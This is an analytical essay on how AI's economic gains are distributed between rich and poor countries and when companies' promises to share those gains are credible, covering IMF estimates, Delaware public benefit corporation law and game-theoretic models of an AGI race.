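The best attempt to compare gains across countries is Fan and Nguyen's (2026) *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. They used Anthropic's samples of about a million Claude conversations, matched to the work tasks they resembled. For each task, they used an estimate of how long it would take with and without AI. Modifying software, for example, takes about 3.5 hours without AI and 18 minutes with it. They then valued the time saved at local wages for that kind of work and scaled the result up to cover other companies' chatbots.

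By one estimate, AI was saving time worth about $2.7 trillion a year by February 2026, with high-income countries accounting for 96% of it. The savings were equal to 4.2% of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6% in middle-income countries and 0.1% in low-income countries.

The 96% figure partly reflects the choice to value time at local wages. An hour saved by an American lawyer who earns $60 an hour counts as much as 20 hours saved by a Kenyan nurse who earns $3 an hour. An extra dollar also does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so many economists assume that a 1% rise in income is worth about the same to everybody. Under that assumption, and with the three groups of countries weighted by population and China left out, the high-income countries' share falls from 96% to about two-thirds. They have only about a fifth of the people, so the split is still very unequal.

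The total is uncertain too. Fan and Nguyen assume that Claude has a quarter of the market, and other reasonable assumptions put the total between $1.6 trillion and $6.1 trillion. They also rely on Claude's estimates of how much time each task took. Anthropic classified 42% of that month's conversations as personal and 12% as coursework, but Fan and Nguyen matched more than 95% of the conversations they could classify to a job task. Their method therefore values much of this non-work use as if it were paid work. The comparison between countries could also be wrong if Claude's users in poor countries differ from people there who use other chatbots.

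With those caveats, Nvidia's and TSMC's combined profits of about $175 billion are between 6% and 7% of the estimated $2.7 trillion. This rough figure is close to the share Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep at first. The share would be 11% with the lowest estimate of the time saved and 3% with the highest.

Fan and Nguyen also measure who benefits within each country. On their index, 0 means the time savings are spread across better- and worse-paid jobs in proportion to the number of workers, and values near 1 mean almost all the savings are in the best-paid jobs. The United States scores 0.49, India 0.84 and Tanzania 0.98. Professionals make up less than 5% of Tanzania's workers, so nearly everyone else, including farmers and shop workers, is getting very little from AI directly. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the concentration fell in 53 of 110 countries.

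Fan and Nguyen leave open whether workers or their employers benefit from the time saved. For example, a translator who finishes in half the time might go home early, take on more clients or lose half her pay.

This evidence strongly supports the claim that rich countries have gained most. It is weaker support for the claim that the leading AI states have, because the high-income group includes Europe, Japan and many other places that don't build the most capable models, and because the data exclude China. Some people in poor countries have also made large gains that the average doesn't show, such as the stronger pupils in the Sierra Leone trial.

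### Whether the gap between countries will widen

Most projections suggest that rich countries will keep gaining more. One of the most detailed, *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues at the IMF, 2025), uses a model of the world economy that accounts for how much of each country's economy consists of work AI could affect, how well prepared the country is to adopt AI, and whether it can get the necessary data and technology. In this model, AI could boost growth in advanced economies more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would narrow the difference but probably not remove it.

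In this projection, poor countries still gain. Suppose AI raises average income by 5% in one country, from $60,000 to $63,000, and by 2% in another, from $1,000 to $1,020. Inequality between the countries rises, although average income grows in both.

The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, forecasts in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* that the global AI market will grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033. It also finds that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, account for 40% of the world's corporate spending on research and development. These figures suggest who will sell AI and therefore earn the profits, but they don't measure how much buyers will gain. If the price of AI fell by half and people bought the same amount, the market would shrink even though customers were better off.

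*The Next Great Divergence* (2025), a UN Development Programme report on Asia and the Pacific, compares countries' skills, infrastructure and institutions, and estimates that AI could raise the region's annual economic growth by around two percentage points. It warns that without better policies, AI could reverse about 50 years of poorer countries catching up with richer ones. The warning is based mainly on how unequal the starting points are, so it is more an assessment of risk than a forecast. Some of the countries that were poorest 50 years ago did not stay behind, including China, which is now a leading state.

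Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz describe a worse possibility in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021). Many countries have escaped poverty by using low wages to attract industries that export to richer countries. If machines become cheaper than even low-paid workers, that advantage disappears.

Suppose sewing a shirt costs $1 in wages in Bangladesh and shipping it to the United States costs 80 cents. An American retailer will import it for $1.80 as long as sewing it in America costs more. If a machine in Ohio can sew the shirt for $1.50, the Bangladeshi factory can compete only by reducing its wage cost to 70 cents. Its workers must then accept a 30% pay cut or lose their jobs. Americans get cheaper shirts and the machine's owners make a profit, but Bangladesh could be poorer than if nobody had invented the machine.

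Chatbots could also reduce service jobs in developing countries. The Philippines has about 1.9 million jobs in call centres and similar work for foreign companies. If an AI system can handle a customer's call for less than a Filipino agent, the work may move to a data centre in another country. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that a government can tax the people who gain from automation and compensate those who lose, but that nobody can do this reliably between countries.

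So far AI has also helped such workers. At an American software company whose customer service agents were mostly in the Philippines, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average and helped the least experienced agents most. The Philippine industry was still adding jobs in 2025. But later AI systems may replace these agents. Poor countries may also gain from cheap medical or legal expertise that they lack. The net effect will depend on how quickly AI takes over their export work and whether they find other things to sell.

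Citizens of the leading states could lose in a similar way. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, based on a model by Korinek and colleagues, considers how AI could affect the American economy by 2030. If AI raises growth to about twice the normal rate, wages stay flat or rise and unemployment remains within its historical range. If growth is faster than any in history, the country becomes far wealthier, but the wages and job prospects of knowledge workers suffer. In that case, people would benefit much more from owning shares than from being American.

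### Gains that the figures miss

People can benefit from AI without using it. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers forecasts of when the monsoon would arrive, based partly on AI weather models, according to the University of Chicago, which worked on the project. A farmer who delayed planting because of the forecast might have saved a season's seed. She would not appear in Microsoft's or Anthropic's figures unless she also used a chatbot, and the value of her crop would not appear in Fan and Nguyen's.

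AI-designed drugs may be the largest benefit missing from the gains so far, because they are still mostly in trials. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published encouraging results for one of them, a treatment for a fatal lung disease, but the trial had only 71 patients, all in China. If a few of these drugs succeed, they could do more good than all the time chatbots have saved, but nobody yet knows who will be able to afford them.

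The history of HIV drugs shows that early figures on who gains from a new technology can be misleading. Effective combination treatment became available in 1996 and cost more than $10,000 a year, so a study in 2000 would have found that nearly all the gains had gone to drug companies and to patients in rich countries. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for $350 a year, and foreign aid later paid for millions of people's treatment. By 2024 more than 30 million people were taking HIV drugs, most of them in Africa, but millions of others had died before they could get treatment.

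## When a promise of broad benefit can be believed

HIV drugs reached poor countries because a competitor cut the price and foreign governments paid, though nobody had promised to do either. Companies and governments that promise to spread AI's gains are asking people to trust them. A sensible listener will ask whether the promise is a credible commitment, meaning one that others can rely on because whoever made it cannot break it or would lose a lot by doing so.

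### Why promises weaken as they become valuable

Suppose a company pledges a share *s* of its profit *P* to the world, and would lose *R* if it broke the pledge. *R* includes the customers and employees who would leave, any legal penalties, and the damage to its reputation. A company that cared only about money would keep the pledge only while:

*sP* < *R*

Suppose a company pledges 10% of its profit, and breaking the pledge would cost it $20 billion. With a profit of $1 billion, it would save only $100 million by breaking the pledge. With a profit of $1 trillion, it would save $100 billion. Breaking the pledge is in the company's financial interest once its profit exceeds $200 billion.

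A smaller pledge is easier to believe. If the company pledged 1% of its profit, it would owe $10 billion on a profit of $1 trillion, and would pay. But a purely self-interested company would refuse to pay more than $20 billion, whatever percentage it had pledged, so *R* (here $20 billion) is the most that such a pledge can be worth.

*R* can change too. A bigger company has more customers to lose, which raises *R*. But a company that makes $1 trillion probably has customers with nowhere else to go, and if AI does most of its research, it has less reason to fear that its researchers will resign. *R* could therefore fall just as *P* rises sharply.

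The model leaves out conscience, and some people keep promises that go against their own interests because they think they should. But outsiders can't easily tell who those people are, and the founders who made a promise may have left by the time it has to be kept.

Likewise, a leading state has little to lose by sharing last year's models, but much more by sharing its most powerful ones.

### Making a promise harder to break

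A company can avoid the problem by handing over shares before anyone knows what they will be worth. If a charity owns 10% of the company, it owns a tenth of the company's value at any level of profit. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* gives two precedents. When the Californian health insurer Health Net became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a nonprofit foundation. The Philadelphia Inquirer, a newspaper that became a public benefit corporation in 2016, belongs entirely to a nonprofit institute. The OpenAI Foundation started with a 26% stake in OpenAI.

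Owning shares in an AI company secures money much better than it secures access to AI. A foundation that owns part of a company gets richer when the company raises its prices, but it may wait years for a dividend, and its stake can shrink if the company issues new shares.

Outside enforcement works best when the penalty grows with the amount left unpaid. Suppose the company in the example signs a contract with a charity, and there is a 90% chance that a court would make it pay in full. Breaking the pledge at a profit of $1 trillion would then save it only $10 billion on average, less than the $20 billion it would lose in customers and reputation. The company would do better to keep the pledge at any profit below $2 trillion. Without outside enforcement, that limit is $200 billion, and a fixed fine of $5 billion would raise it only to $250 billion.

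A court can order a company to pay 10% of its profit, but would struggle to order the company to "benefit humanity". Enforcement also requires someone with the authority to act, such as the attorneys general who oversee OpenAI's charity, and it depends on the government not changing the law.

Independent directors are better suited to a vague promise, because they can judge what it requires. A director who owns no shares also gains nothing from the $100 billion, so even a small *R* may be enough. But directors know only what the staff tell them, and somebody can appoint or overrule them.

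None of this deters a company from breaking its promise if nobody would notice, so companies also need to publish measures of what they have done. Useful measures might be how many people in low-income countries use a service each month and what share of their income it costs. The company would have to choose the measures before it knew the results, and let an outsider check the results.

In September 2026 President Trump reached an agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI that has some of these features, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the accord, under which each company is to have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. But the accord is voluntary and has no penalties, and the companies don't have to publish the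 audits, so the public might never learn that a company had broken it. It also covers only safety, so a company could comply fully without sharing the benefits of its AI.

Irreversible release leaves a developer unable to go back on its promise. Google can't take back the protein structures that researchers have downloaded, and Moonshot can't take back Kimi K3, however much either could now earn by charging for them. But nobody can undo a mistaken release either, so this approach suits protein structures much better than a model that can break into computers. It also guarantees access only to the version already released, and the most important promise may be about the next version.

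### What Delaware law enforces

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so Delaware law is the main way to enforce their public purposes in court. That law requires their directors to balance the public benefit against the interests of stockholders and other people the company affects.

The intended beneficiaries can't enforce this duty. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a director owes no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. One practical reason for this rule is that if anyone on Earth could sue Anthropic for failing humanity, plaintiffs would make conflicting demands, such as cheaper access to Claude and an end to new model releases.

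Only stockholders can sue over the balancing duty, and they must own a minimum stake, individually or jointly. In an unlisted company the minimum is 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, that is about $17 billion of stock, and only a handful of investors own that much. In a listed company the minimum is 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares.

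That $2 million holding is about 1/750,000 of Anthropic, so the stock market listing made it far easier to bring a lawsuit. A health charity in Malawi could buy enough shares to qualify, though it would also have to meet the usual conditions for stockholder suits, such as having owned the shares when the directors made the disputed decision.

The charity would probably still lose. The statute protects a decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless the decision was so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself count as a conflict. Law360's analysis, by two Delaware lawyers, compares this protection to the business judgment rule, under which courts leave most business decisions to directors.

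Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, but its courts first directly addressed the duties of a PBC's directors on 29 July 2026, according to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. The company in that case, MPower Financing, makes student loans. In early 2025 it was so short of cash that it was about to breach a condition of its debts. Two of its lenders offered about $28 million in new loans, on terms that would let them convert their debt into shares. Conversion would raise their stake from about a quarter of the company's stock to nearly 85%.

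Other stockholders sued the directors who had approved the deal, arguing that the directors should have searched harder for a better price, as Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) explains. The court dismissed the case because directors of a PBC must inform themselves about all three interests, and the plaintiffs had properly challenged only the work on price. The plaintiffs also argued that "no balancing occurred", but they did so late and gave no supporting facts.

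In the first decided case, investors wanted more money, and the public purpose helped the directors defend themselves. No court has yet ruled on a claim that a PBC's directors neglected the public. If Anthropic doubled its prices in India, a stockholder would need to show that the directors had a conflict of interest, had failed to inform themselves about Indian users, or had made an absurd decision. A briefing paper and a recorded discussion would probably defeat the claim. The law protects directors who want to keep an expensive promise but does little to make unwilling directors keep it.

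The reporting rules are also weak. Delaware requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement only every two years. The directors choose the objectives and the standards for measuring them, and the company can keep the statement private unless its own rules say otherwise. Ebrahim writes that a PBC must report every year to its shareholders and the public, which OpenAI agreed to do but Delaware does not require.

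### How competition affects promises

A promise can also fail because keeping it would help a competitor. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of winning the large reward for building AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt every company.

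They find that when more companies share the same total resources, more of those resources go to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of companies, each keeps racing even though, on average, it stands to lose more from AGI than it gains. Dziuda explained to UChicago News in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a company that drops out would still suffer if a catastrophe happened, so it might as well try to win.

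A simpler example with two companies shows how this can happen. Suppose building AGI carries a fixed 40% risk of a catastrophe that would cost each company's owners $900 billion. Otherwise, the winner earns $500 billion. The expected prize is $300 billion, and each company's expected loss is $360 billion. If both companies race, each has a 50% chance of winning. The table shows what one company can expect.

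| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | $0 | −$360 billion |
| Company races | −$60 billion | −$210 billion |

Each company does best to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. A believable promise to hold back could therefore stop the race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states competing to build superintelligence face the same kind of trust dilemma.

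If a catastrophe would cost each company only $500 billion, the expected loss falls to $200 billion. A company that races alone now gains $100 billion on average, so it will race whatever its rival does. When both race, each loses $50 billion. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise by one company would let the other win. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin thinks the leading American companies see their situation this way. Investors add to the pressure. AI stocks fell in the days after Amodei and his rivals called for a slowdown in September 2026.

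In the Chicago model, one company's credible commitment to safety leads its competitors to slow down. Gan uses a different model to estimate how much this might achieve. Gan assumes that three companies each spend half their computing power on research, and that this carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one company almost stopped its research, the other two would cut theirs only to 35% of their computing power, and the risk would fall to 57%. If all three almost stopped, it would fall to 6%. The scenario is invented, so the comparison between these figures matters more than their exact values.

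Gan's model also suggests that sharing the winnings could make the race safer. When the winner's prize falls from half of the industry's value to a quarter, the companies cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to about 8%, and the risk drops to 49%. A windfall clause that bound every company could have a similar effect, because it would take the most from the winner. A flat 10% pledge would not, because it would reduce every company's earnings by the same proportion.

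The Chicago model has important limits. Its companies make one decision and never respond to their rivals' later choices. It contains no estimate of the actual risk, and its results depend on how the race works. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) presents an earlier model in which extra competitors make the players less reckless.

Theorists also disagree about whether danger itself makes companies careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking companies that watch each other and adjust their speed. If the risk is high enough, constant racing is no longer a stable outcome, and the companies can restrain each other without any government. Restraint becomes harder if they can hide their newest models. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would make it harder to hide a lead, so they would be useful even if they had no power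 to stop anything. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the winner gets nearly everything, and the size of the catastrophe has no effect on a company's decision to race.

### Whether a worse actor would win

Companies and governments often defend racing on the grounds that someone worse would otherwise win. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay that criticises this argument, sums it up as "if we don't build it, then they will". A company could use the same reasoning to excuse a broken promise. It might say that it had to stop offering cheap access, or drop a pledge that disadvantaged its investors, because a less scrupulous rival was catching up.

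This defence is sometimes right, but showing that the rival would be worse is not enough. Suppose the outcome for humanity is worth 100 points if a company wins and keeps its promise, 40 if it wins after breaking the promise, and 20 if its rival wins. If breaking the promise gives the company a 50% chance of winning, the average outcome is 30 points. If keeping it lowers that chance to 45%, the average is 56. In this example, the company should keep its promise unless doing so would cut its chance of winning below 12.5%.

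The defence of breaking promises is stronger when the promise is minor. If breaking one would reduce the value of the company winning only from 100 points to 90, the company should break it if keeping it would lower the chance of winning below about 44%. For example, it could reasonably delay a discount so that it can buy chips. But abandoning the whole plan to share the gains would remove most of the reason for wanting that company to win.

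A promise to share profits after winning also doesn't reduce the company's budget during the race. It could still deter investors, which was OpenAI's problem with the profit cap, but the company would need to show that it couldn't raise enough money on those terms.

Leonard Dung and a co-author argue in *Against racing to AGI* that people who favour racing underestimate its risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, a race for it could provoke a war or end with nobody in control of the technology. A government that stresses what it would gain by winning gives its rivals more reason to stop it.

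Both sides can also use the defence at the same time, since an American company can point to Chinese censorship and a Chinese company can point to the US government's ban on foreign users. A company that made the argument sincerely could state in advance which actions by a rival would release it from a promise, and let independent directors decide whether the rival had taken them.

### The case against binding promises

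Binding promises can be unwise because nobody knows what AI will be like in ten years. According to Ebrahim, OpenAI's original purpose was to make its findings public and free of royalties. That sounded generous in 2015. If OpenAI had irrevocably promised to publish everything, it would now have to release models that can find and exploit weaknesses in other people's computers.

This is a good reason to leave the method open, but a company can still bind itself to the result. It could promise to spend a fixed share of its profits on people in poorer countries, and let independent trustees choose between free access, medicines and cash. If the company wanted to change the promise, the trustees could insist on something of equal value.

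A company that falls behind may have no profits to share. Suppose a company that pledges 10% of its profits has a one in five chance of making $1 trillion. Its pledge is worth $20 billion on average. If pledging 50% deterred so many investors that the chance fell to one in fifty, the pledge would be worth only $10 billion. A company that wants to do the most good should therefore sometimes promise less.

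A company that falls behind can still deliver some benefit. Moonshot and DeepSeek have given away their best models partly because they were behind and wanted users. Losing the lead weakens a promise of future profits more than it weakens a promise of useful products, because other companies may supply those products anyway.

The most serious objection is that good outcomes may not require promises or good motives. In Nordhaus's study, American innovators kept about 2% of the value they created, mainly because competitors copied them. Most of them had presumably promised the public nothing. On this view, governments should protect competition, fund help for people whom markets don't serve, and focus less on companies' missions.

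Relying on competition to hold down prices is probably the better approach for today's chatbots, which have many suppliers. It offers much less protection if one company builds a system that nobody else can match. A company could leave its current prices to the market and still bind itself now to share the profits from such a system, before it knows whether it will be the one to build it.
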